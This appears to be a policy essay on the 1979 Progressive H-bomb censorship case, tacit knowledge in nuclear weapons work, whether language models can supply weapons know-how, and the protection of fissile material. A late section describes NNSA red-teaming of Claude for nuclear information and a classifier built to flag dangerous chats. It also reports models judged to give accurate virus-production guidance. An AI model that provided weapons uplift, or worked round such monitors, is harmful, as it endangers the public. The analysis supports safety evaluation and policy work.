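Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed his copy of the draft to Rathjens, who phoned the magazine to argue against publication. When the editors refused to drop the article, Rathjens sent the draft to the Department of Energy. Morland took this as a sign that his account was accurate.

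The editors then submitted the final version themselves. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the ruling that later stopped publication, the department received the article on 27 February with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. The department already had a draft, so the request revealed little. Day and the editor, Erwin Knoll, were also prepared for a legal fight, having told Morland that the article would make a great test case. Morland, too, hoped to challenge the Atomic Energy Act.

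On 1 March the department's general counsel phoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data, the "born secret" category of nuclear information. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the restricted parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued on 8 March. The judge in Madison withdrew from the case, and Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, took it over. He issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and, after a hearing, a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which barred publication until the court reached a final decision.

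### What the two sides argued

Lawyers call an order that stops publication in advance a prior restraint, and American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. The main exception came from a 1931 case, in which the Court remarked that a government at war could stop people from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. As far as Warren knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in the way the government now wanted.

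The government did not accuse anyone of leaking. The lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that, under the "born secret" rule, the government only had to show that the article met the legal definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had reason to believe publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Government lawyers argued that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. They also argued that the rest could be secret even if every piece of it was public. They said public facts could become dangerous once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, and the government claimed the right to censor the result. The secretaries of state and defence swore that publication would make the spread of hydrogen bombs more likely.

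The most influential scientific witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical physicists at wartime Los Alamos. In his affidavit, he said that sizeable portions of the article described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. He had not found these concepts in the public literature, and he did not believe that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them.

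The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. They said the government was trying to justify peacetime censorship with conjecture. Knoll said publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on an "oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

If the technical details were already easy to find, as the defence claimed, it was harder to explain why readers needed this article to supply them. Warren could think of no plausible reason why a debate about nuclear policy required them. Even DeVolpi and colleagues, who supported the magazine in court, had thought when they first read the draft that Morland could make his case against secrecy with far less detail.

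### The judge's reasoning

Warren accepted that combining public facts can create a secret. Morland had needed the skill to pick out relevant information and to ask the right questions or guess well. Warren compared him to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few other readers could have done.

This seems right as a description of research, and it matches the experience of the Livermore designers. But it has no obvious limit as a legal rule, because it would let the government suppress almost any sufficiently intelligent article about nuclear weapons. The secret may also have given little protection. If an economics graduate could put the pieces together in about a year, a foreign government with a team of physicists presumably could too.

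Warren thought the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide to the hydrogen bomb. Several affidavits had convinced him that a country could not build the weapon without a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists and technicians. But he thought the article might let a medium-sized nation move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He cited French physicists of the late 1930s who had left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, a mistake no other physicist noticed for about a year.

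He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first one exploded, which suggested to him that the secret was not easy to find. This is weak evidence, because most of the other countries had no fission bomb to start from, and many did not want one.

In the end Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe important rights but could be corrected later, while a wrong ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would be irreversible. He concluded that the article was like a report of troop movements in wartime and fell within the old exception.

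Judge Warren compared the size of the two harms but almost ignored how likely they were. If any chance of annihilation is enough, the government can win every such case by naming a large enough disaster. Warren also first found that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster, then a few paragraphs later that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". The later finding roughly matched the standard two justices had set in the Pentagon Papers case. But the damage is hardly immediate if another country must first spend years building a weapons industry.

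Warren had tried to avoid issuing the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the two sides to settle out of court and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the two sides a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge to mediate over the deletions. According to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from the time, the magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused because they did not consider press freedom negotiable.

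### The open shelves at Los Alamos

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a Livermore report on the 1956 weapon tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library, and mailed copies to newspapers. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, citing this report and another that had been in the same library. On 11 June both sides agreed in writing that the second report revealed the three concepts the government had described as the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

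In his second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (Warren, 1979), dated 15 June, Judge Warren kept the injunction in place and listed the concepts as "separate stages, compression and radiation coupling". The department had declassified the two reports by mistake and removed them from the shelves as soon as it found out. Warren held that such a mistake did not put them in the public domain. He wrote that whether foreign scientists or spies had already read them was a matter of conjecture.

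He also dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles published since March because they only speculated about the concepts, while Morland described all three accurately and in detail. But he acknowledged that information on possibly two of the three had been public even in March. By then the injunction depended mainly on radiation coupling.

The ruling makes sense as law, since otherwise one careless reviewer could end the government's right to protect a secret, but it makes less sense as a way to keep foreign governments from learning the secret. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, investigated the mistake. Its report, *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), describes one very sensitive document that the public could read from July 1975 to May 1979, with no record kept of who read or copied it.

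The Energy Department and its predecessors had declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976, taking shortcuts and using some reviewers who did not understand the subject. Officials later rechecked one group of documents and found that about 6% should have stayed secret, according to GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979). Checking the library's shelves could not show whether anyone had taken information from the documents, whereas an inventory of a plutonium store can show whether material is missing.

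### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

Before the government sued, a foreign reader could not have known whether Morland was right. The Argonne physicists could not tell how closely his diagrams matched real warheads, or whether a weapon built that way would work. The government removed much of that doubt by stating in public affidavits that the article described basic concepts of American thermonuclear weapons. DeVolpi and colleagues complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Department of Energy then classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it.

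The court proceedings also led to a better description of the secret. Morland and the editors had refused security clearances, so their own lawyers could not tell them what was in the secret filings. In one, the defence listed three concepts that it thought the government objected to, and the department's classification official replied with his own list. Morland, who read both lists after the case ended, considered the official's vaguer but more accurate. Several of the ideas that the government had tried to suppress turned out to be wrong. Morland used the censored court papers and other material that had surfaced during the dispute to correct his article, and the magazine printed a full page of corrections a month after the original.

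Bethe and Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapon designer who supported the magazine, argued about this in private letters between April and July 1979. The letters appear in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002). Kidder wrote that the government had announced to the world, "with much fanfare", that someone with only an undergraduate degree in economics had discovered the secret. This would encourage any country that didn't know the secret to look for it.

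Bethe agreed that the publicity was an incentive, but asked what the government should have done. He argued that if it had to stay silent whenever objecting would draw attention, it could never protect a major military secret. Kidder answered that the government should act only when the information was both important and really secret. If it was going to lose the case, he said, it would have done better to let the article appear without comment.

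Kidder's advice is sound for an article like Morland's, whose author had no official standing and whose readers would have had to guess which parts to trust. But the government also sued to set a precedent. When an editor of the *Los Angeles Times* asked whether he cared about the precedent or the article, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger said, "Both. Either would be sufficient."

### Hansen's letter and the end of the case

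Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first entry that the Energy Department classified would win. During the *Progressive* case, without having seen Morland's article, he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing how he thought the weapon worked. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. He circulated copies of the letter, which the department classified, and the government obtained an order forbidding *The Daily Californian* to print it.

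The *Madison Press Connection* published the letter on Sunday 16 September. The next day the Justice Department announced that it was dropping both cases, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. Knoll said that the lawsuit had cost the magazine $150,000 by then. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

Hansen's letter was a surprising reason for the government to drop the case. Morland thought it contained obvious errors, and Warren had already ruled that loose or speculative accounts did not make the concepts public. DeVolpi and colleagues suspected the government was relieved to have a way to end the case. An appeals court had heard it only days before, and the government had been arguing there that the First Amendment did not protect technical information at all. By withdrawing, the government avoided a decision that might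 have struck down the "born secret" rule.

The injunction was also becoming useless, because it applied to one magazine and its author while other people were working out the same concepts. The *Chicago Tribune* had told the government it planned to print parts of Hansen's letter. In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, published with Morland's article, *The Progressive* counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated at least one of the concepts.

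Energy Department officials began looking for leakers. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from that month, said they seemed more interested in finding out who had leaked the contents of the secret court filings than in prosecuting the newspaper. A year later the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute anyone.

### What remains of the law

The appeals court vacated the injunction after the government withdrew. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* nevertheless says that Warren's opinion provides a precedent for later decisions about classification. Any such precedent is weak, because a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts and no higher court endorsed this one, though another judge could find its reasoning persuasive. DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that the precedent had yet to be set. The columnist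 Anthony Lewis was more worried, because the government had silenced a magazine for six months and a later administration could point to that.

Two congressional subcommittees held hearings after the case, but Congress left the statute's "born secret" rule in place. The case did not settle whether the government may constitutionally apply that rule to a private person who works from public sources. The same question now arises for the output of a language model.

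### Who has built hydrogen bombs since

At most two countries seem to have joined the original five countries with hydrogen bombs since 1979. India said it had tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, but outside experts, and later one of the Indian scientists involved, doubted that it had worked as planned. North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017. The explosion was large enough to make the claim plausible, but outsiders could not confirm the design. Israel may also have worked on such weapons.

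Nobody has publicly linked any of these programmes to Morland's article. A letter to the editor reproduced in Western Washington University's *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?* says there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of it. But weapons programmes are secret, so India and North Korea could have used the article without anyone finding out. Still, the gaps of 19 and 38 years make it unlikely that the article set off a rush to build hydrogen bombs.

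Bethe's predictions allow a slightly better test. He was not very worried about West Germany or Japan, which could probably work out the principle but had decided against nuclear weapons. He worried more about South Africa and Argentina, and somewhat less about India and Brazil, whose scientists might not find the main idea on their own. South Africa never went beyond fission bombs, and Argentina and Brazil built no nuclear weapons. Of the four, only India has claimed to have a hydrogen bomb, and it could already make fission explosives when the article appeared.

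### The case for delay

Bethe argued only that secrecy delayed the spread of the hydrogen bomb. His main evidence was France, which had competent scientists and badly wanted the bomb but, as he remembered it, took ten years to get from its first fission test to its first thermonuclear one. He had the date of the first French test wrong. The actual interval was about eight and a half years, which was still the longest among the five countries that had tested hydrogen bombs by then.

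| Country | First fission test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

(The Soviet Union had tested a less powerful weapon that drew some of its energy from fusion in 1953.)

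The French case is evidence against the view that only material matters. France could already produce fissile material and make fission bombs, and it may well have taken years longer to build a hydrogen bomb because its scientists lacked an idea. But China, which was much poorer, took less than a third as long. Kidder pointed out that technical and political problems could also have slowed the French, and that they did not have access to later disclosures. In 1976, for example, a Soviet physicist spoke openly to American scientists about fusion research that relied on one of the concepts, and the US government phoned their laboratories to ask them to keep quiet about it.

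Kidder thought that any country able to build a fission bomb could assemble a group of physicists who would find such disclosures in the literature and work out the rest. Bethe had doubted that anyone would put the scattered articles together. In his last note to Kidder, he wrote, "I still disagree with your assessment of the French", but conceded that Kidder was right about two of the published items. Kidder took this concession to mean that the secret had been public for years, but the note is too short to be sure that Bethe meant that.

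Delaying a weapon by even a few years can matter. Warren mentioned Hitler's V-weapons, which came too late to change the course of the war. A government that wants a weapon today may also fall or change its mind. South Africa, for example, gave up its bombs about ten years after the *Progressive* case. Delay is most useful when other governments use the time for diplomacy or to stop a programme.

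Kidder worried that secrecy would help nuclear weapons spread, because people who trusted in it would put too little effort into controlling fissile material. He called the availability of that material "the only real limitation" on the spread of nuclear weapons. He also argued that a state could perhaps acquire a fission bomb without any test, but would need an unpredictable number of tests, at least one of them large, to be confident in a hydrogen bomb. Other countries might respond with sanctions or even an attack, and he expected that risk to matter far more to a government than anything in Morland's article.

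Bethe accepted that building the weapon was a major undertaking, but wrote that he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line of defence for as long as feasible. This argument is more persuasive than the claim that publication would cause immediate harm. It justifies keeping official documents locked up, which has few drawbacks and may delay a rival, but it is a poor reason to sue someone who has already worked out the main ideas. By then other people can work them out too, and they can infer from the lawsuit that they are on the right track.

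## Practical know-how, and whether language models supply it

The Livermore physicists designed a bomb on paper and Morland described one in a magazine, but none of them had to build one. The main challenge to the view that the secret of the bomb is out comes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and which disappears if they die without training successors. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but almost nobody could teach in writing. If they are right, leaked designs are less useful than they seem, and the difficulty of acquiring skill, not just the scarcity of fissile material, has limited the spread of nuclear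 weapons.

### What the weapon designers said

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly between 1989 and 1991. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), a collection that reprints the article, lists them by name, including Edward Teller, who founded Livermore, and Ray Kidder, who had argued with Bethe about the *Progressive* case. The interviewers had no security clearances and asked only about unclassified matters, so they learned how designers worked but nothing about particular weapons.

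By then designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they said the programs were approximations and didn't capture everything they knew. One said that even the newest left out "major pieces of physics". Designers corrected the programs against test explosions and thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Beyond that they relied on judgement. A physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and found that he couldn't.

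Manufacturing the weapons also took judgement. Written specifications were never complete, and production workers learned to fill the gaps. When parts got nicked or scratched, factory staff asked the designers whether the damage mattered. Livermore was answering 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

Many of these witnesses wanted to continue nuclear testing, and it helped their case if computers could not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but pointed out that the few laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not deny it either.

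A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, which are small and light and leave little margin for error. Heavier, simpler designs leave more room for error. The interviews are therefore good evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal, but weaker evidence about building a first bomb.

### Countries that started from someone else's bomb

The history of later weapons programmes is more direct evidence about building a first bomb. If a good description of a bomb were enough, a country that had such a description should have taken much less time than the Americans did.

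The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and said his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. The British work still took five years, and by 1952 more than a thousand people were working on the weapon alone. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and then spent several years learning to make it work.

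MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the better-documented programmes.

| Country | Development began | First test | Personal contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None existed | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | No evidence of it |

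All four later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project. But each had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, and the dates don't show which job caused the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this and declined to estimate how long the design work alone would take.

Only Livermore had fissile material from the start. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, its cleared staff could draw on the American stockpile and read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. Livermore's first successful test was in March 1955. This is the clearest known case of capable people who had both the material and the documents and still failed at first. But they had tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so their failures may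 reflect ambition as much as inexperience.

The best argument against MacKenzie and Spinardi comes from the same history. The Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without veterans of an earlier programme to teach them. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapon designers who visited as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Yet the first tests by all three countries, and by Britain, seem to have worked. If the necessary skill could come only from experienced designers, at least one of those tests should have failed. Competent engineers seem able to develop the skill themselves if a government gives them enough time, money and colleagues.

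Dennis reached much the same view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. He thought a programme without tacit knowledge would fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, and he called the lack of it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The need for skill, like the secrecy Bethe defended, therefore slows a programme and gives other governments time to act.

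Skill may be the easier of the two to control, because in some ways it is more like material than information. A few dozen people had it, each took years to train, and each could work in only one place at a time. The United States set up programmes to keep former Soviet weapon scientists from selling their expertise, although Dennis thinks that one specialist taught Iranian engineers despite them.

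Fissile material is scarce partly because producing it also takes skill. Iraq began its weapons programme in the mid-1970s and bought a great deal of equipment abroad, but a shortage of skilled people held back both its uranium enrichment and its weapon design. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, none of them final, and still did not have enough fissile material for a bomb. Libya later had similar trouble with equipment it had bought.

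### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. A government that wanted the bomb again would have its old documents, but it would have to go through something like the original process of invention. Their argument challenges the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics will always be in textbooks.

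They gave three reasons not to overstate this. Everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, which had been in doubt before 1945. Related skills would survive in the nuclear power industry and in civilian and military work with explosives. And a group that wanted only a crude weapon might not need most of the expertise that national programmes had built up. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that their research did not rule out someone putting together a crude device reasonably quickly. They thought South Africa had taken such short cuts to some extent.

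They called guarding material the key component of the existing system and did not offer tacit knowledge as a substitute. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction. In a disarmed world with good intelligence agencies, it might slow a government trying to rebuild its arsenal enough for others to notice.

Nobody has tested this, because no nuclear state has stopped work for anywhere near two generations. A short pause in American testing from 1958 to 1961 hints at what might happen. Older interviewees recalled that people, particularly the younger staff, began to trust their computer predictions too much during those years. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

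The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, but its laboratories have used supercomputers and small underground experiments to train a new generation, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Senior managers there still say that the reliability of the weapons rests on expert judgement. This suggests that a rich government can preserve much of the skill without full tests if it keeps funding the work, but it is weak evidence of what would survive if the laboratories closed. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, along with dismantling the institutions and materials and changing what the weapons mean to people.

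### What a language model can pass on

Tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. Since the 1940s, computers and commercial equipment have also reduced the need for such skill in parts of weapons work. Language models might reduce it further, because unlike a book they can answer questions and suggest why something has gone wrong.

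Language models learn mainly from what people have written down, but the designers complained that they could not write down what they knew, and much of what they did write is classified. A model trained on public text should therefore be most useful for reading the open literature and doing calculations, the part of the work that the Livermore experiment tested.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the Livermore design. A model that did the calculations reliably could let a small group manage without physicists as good as those three, though someone would still have to choose the right calculations and notice when an answer made no sense.

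Help from a language model would matter less to a government than to a small group, because a government could hire three good physicists and would spend most of its money on other things. A small group would still have to obtain fissile material and handle it safely.

Two recent expert assessments agree that material remains the main obstacle. Lackner and Kara (2025) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation after meetings between nuclear security specialists and AI developers. They think a non-state group might be able to build a crude device from public information, so they see access to material as the bottleneck. They are more worried that AI could help someone get past the guards. A model could quickly sort through the many public documents about nuclear sites, which are too long and technical for most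 criminals to use. The experts expected models to help mainly with choosing a target and planning an attack, though some doubted that the newest models added much to older software.

If they are right, AI threatens physical protection more than it threatens the secrecy of weapon designs. Governments have relied on the volume of public records to hide weaknesses, which limited what people could learn without anyone having to enforce it. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) expects the work of reducing this risk to fall disproportionately on the people who run and protect nuclear sites, since AI companies cannot fix weaknesses in the sites.

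The other assessment, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. Most of it concerns the use of AI in military command. But in a paper written for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that the bomb never had one essential secret that, if kept, could have stopped its spread, so control has concentrated on material. Neither group tested any models, so the two reports are informed opinion about what limits a bomb builder, but weaker evidence about what current models can do.

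### The nuclear classifier

The most direct tests are partly secret. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure setting trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the arrangement that November, a month after President Joe Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. Anthropic did not say in its later announcement how much the testers had learned.

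The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones, and announced it in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Because the NNSA could not hand over secrets, it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so it wrote hundreds of artificial ones for testing, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

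Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. Hardly any conversations with real users are harmful, so even a small false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags. The perfect score on harmless test conversations doesn't rule out such a rate. If there were 100 of them, for instance, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

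Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. It flagged some harmless ones in which people were discussing news from the Middle East, but a second step that reviewed several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught deliberately suspicious requests from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but nobody can count the harmful conversations the classifier missed.

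Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, dismissed Anthropic's promise as security theatre. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. The Livermore experiment is a good answer to this, because its designers never saw any either. A model that reasons well enough might put public facts together as they did. Khlaaf's argument is more convincing for tacit knowledge, which the designers could not have put in a training set.

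### Whether a model can be born secret

The "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act also applies to secrets someone works out from public facts. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University conclude that a model that gives a user instructions for a bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has combined only public sources.

They distinguish between models that a company runs on its own computers and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company can filter its model's outputs, so perhaps only the forbidden outputs would be secret. The publisher of an open-weight model has no reliable way to filter it after release. If users can retrieve the information from the weights, the weights themselves might have been born secret during training. Publishing them could then be illegal, and it would also be irreversible.

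The law requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the information will be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could show reason to believe fairly easily, because Judge Warren treated it as settled in the *Progressive* case once he had found the article dangerous. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models might help people make weapons, and the government could use those warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the risk.

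This reading of the statute is plausible, but Zhang and Henderson overstate the risk in claiming a "high chance" of liability for combining public sources. Their main precedent is Warren's preliminary ruling, which binds no other court. A judge would also have to decide whether the company or the user had communicated the information, and would face the constitutional question that the government avoided in 1979.

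Enforcement would run into Kidder's objection as well. If the government sued over a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, it would be telling all of them that the model contained something worth looking for. Testing models before release would work better. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a procedure that both small and large developers can use. They also warn that the federal law may override state laws on nuclear information from AI. They end by asking whether restricting information is the right approach at all if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

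### Why the same loss would cost more in biology

A government that fails to protect information about nuclear weapons can still protect the material needed to build them. Controlling material is much less effective against biological weapons. No ingredient of a biological weapon is as scarce as plutonium, and companies sell synthetic DNA for ordinary research, though they can screen orders. Living agents also multiply, so someone can take a small sample, grow more, and leave the original stock looking untouched. Inventories therefore protect microbe collections less well than plutonium stores, so preventing biological weapons depends more on secrecy and on the difficulty of laboratory work.

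Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make a bomb, as well as past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, and conclude that words can convey most of the knowledge such projects need. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus from commercially available synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate.

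They did not show that a beginner could have followed it. An expert reading instructions may fill in gaps without noticing, and those gaps are where tacit knowledge is supposed to matter. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person succeeded at a chemistry task, but not how many others would fail.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than an expert's opinion of written answers, and it supports the view that practical skill is still a barrier.

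The models may still have helped, because a trial with only 153 people could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The trial also tested novices, and someone with some laboratory training might make better use of the same advice. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for those available in late 2026.

Brent and McKelvey may therefore still be right about newer models or more persistent users. AI companies and governments have more reason to guard against that possibility in biology than in nuclear weapons design, because someone who learned every skill needed to build a nuclear weapon from a model would still have to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

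## Guarding weapon material after Ted Taylor's warning

A group that could never build a reactor or an enrichment plant might still steal fissile material from someone who had one. Wellerstein credits Theodore Taylor with starting the real alarm about such theft. Taylor had designed some of the smallest and some of the most powerful fission bombs the United States ever tested while at Los Alamos, and he came to believe that a few people with stolen material could make a crude one. The journalist John McPhee toured American nuclear sites with him and made him the subject of *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). That year Taylor and Mason Willrich, a law professor, put the case to policymakers in *Nuclear Theft* (Willrich and Taylor, 1974), a report to the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project. They warned that one successful theft could let a small group threaten many lives and a country's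 social order.

At the time, the US Atomic Energy Commission was proposing to base the world's future energy supply on breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. Plutonium would then have travelled between plants as an ordinary commercial fuel. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, India had also just tested a bomb, in May 1974, using plutonium it had separated for supposedly peaceful purposes.

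### Why a terrorist could accept a worse bomb

The physicists in the Livermore experiment had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, because they were standing in for a government. Taylor pointed out that a terrorist needs a much smaller yield. A bomb of under one kiloton, less than a fifteenth of the Hiroshima yield, could kill enough people for any terrorist's purpose if it exploded in the right place.

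A terrorist group can also accept an unreliable bomb. A government that relies on a bomb for deterrence wants to be confident it will work, but a terrorist group might be satisfied with a small explosion, or a fair chance of one. The main criticism of the Livermore design, that nobody could trust its predicted yield, would hardly matter to such a group, but the group would still need the fissile material.

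Taylor may have underestimated the practical work of building a bomb. He was one of the best bomb designers of his time, and people that skilled easily forget how hard a job is for beginners. But MacKenzie and Spinardi, who stressed tacit knowledge more than anyone, accepted that someone might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear explosion in the half-century since Taylor's warning. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear material in the 1990s, and as far as is known, neither obtained any usable in a bomb. This fits Taylor's view that access to material is decisive, but it fits the opposite view equally well, because neither group got far enough to show whether it could have built a bomb. Guarding the material makes sense on either view because it does not depend on guessing how skilled the thieves are.

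### The Princeton term paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, set out to prove that designing a bomb was easy. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips needed a good mark in an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. He collected public documents and guessed at one part he could not find. Dyson gave an A to the resulting design, which Phillips thought someone could build for $2,000, not counting the plutonium.

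Phillips called himself a below-average physics student. In a passage that Zhang and Henderson quote, he said a workable design from such a student would show Washington that it had to control the production and use of plutonium more tightly. Like Morland after him, he needed publicity to make an argument about secrecy, so he and Dyson went to the press. The government classified the paper. French and Pakistani callers asked Phillips for a copy, and he refused.

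Phillips's paper adds little to the technical evidence. Nobody tested the design, and critics said he had no good way of knowing how it would perform, an objection they also made to the Livermore design. The Livermore result was far better evidence, but it was secret. Phillips gave the public an example it could follow, and he concluded that governments should guard plutonium better rather than hide the physics.

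### Rules for guarding material

The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), a plan for the next edition of its recommendations on physical protection, dates the first edition to 1972, two years before Taylor's warning appeared in book form. The agency has revised the recommendations six times, most recently in 2011, and aims to publish the next edition in 2029.

The recommendations match protection to how useful the material is to a bomb maker. The strictest category starts at 2 kg of plutonium (a quarter of a significant quantity) or 5 kg of U-235 in HEU (a fifth), so a site holding slightly less than a bomb's worth still falls under the strictest rules. Such material should be kept in a guarded area open only to people who have passed a trustworthiness check, and the guards must be able to call in a response force.

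IAEA membership does not require a country to follow these recommendations, but many governments cite them in national law. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, also use them to decide whether a buyer's protection is good enough. Some agreements between supplier and customer countries make the recommendations binding for the material supplied, as *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* explains.

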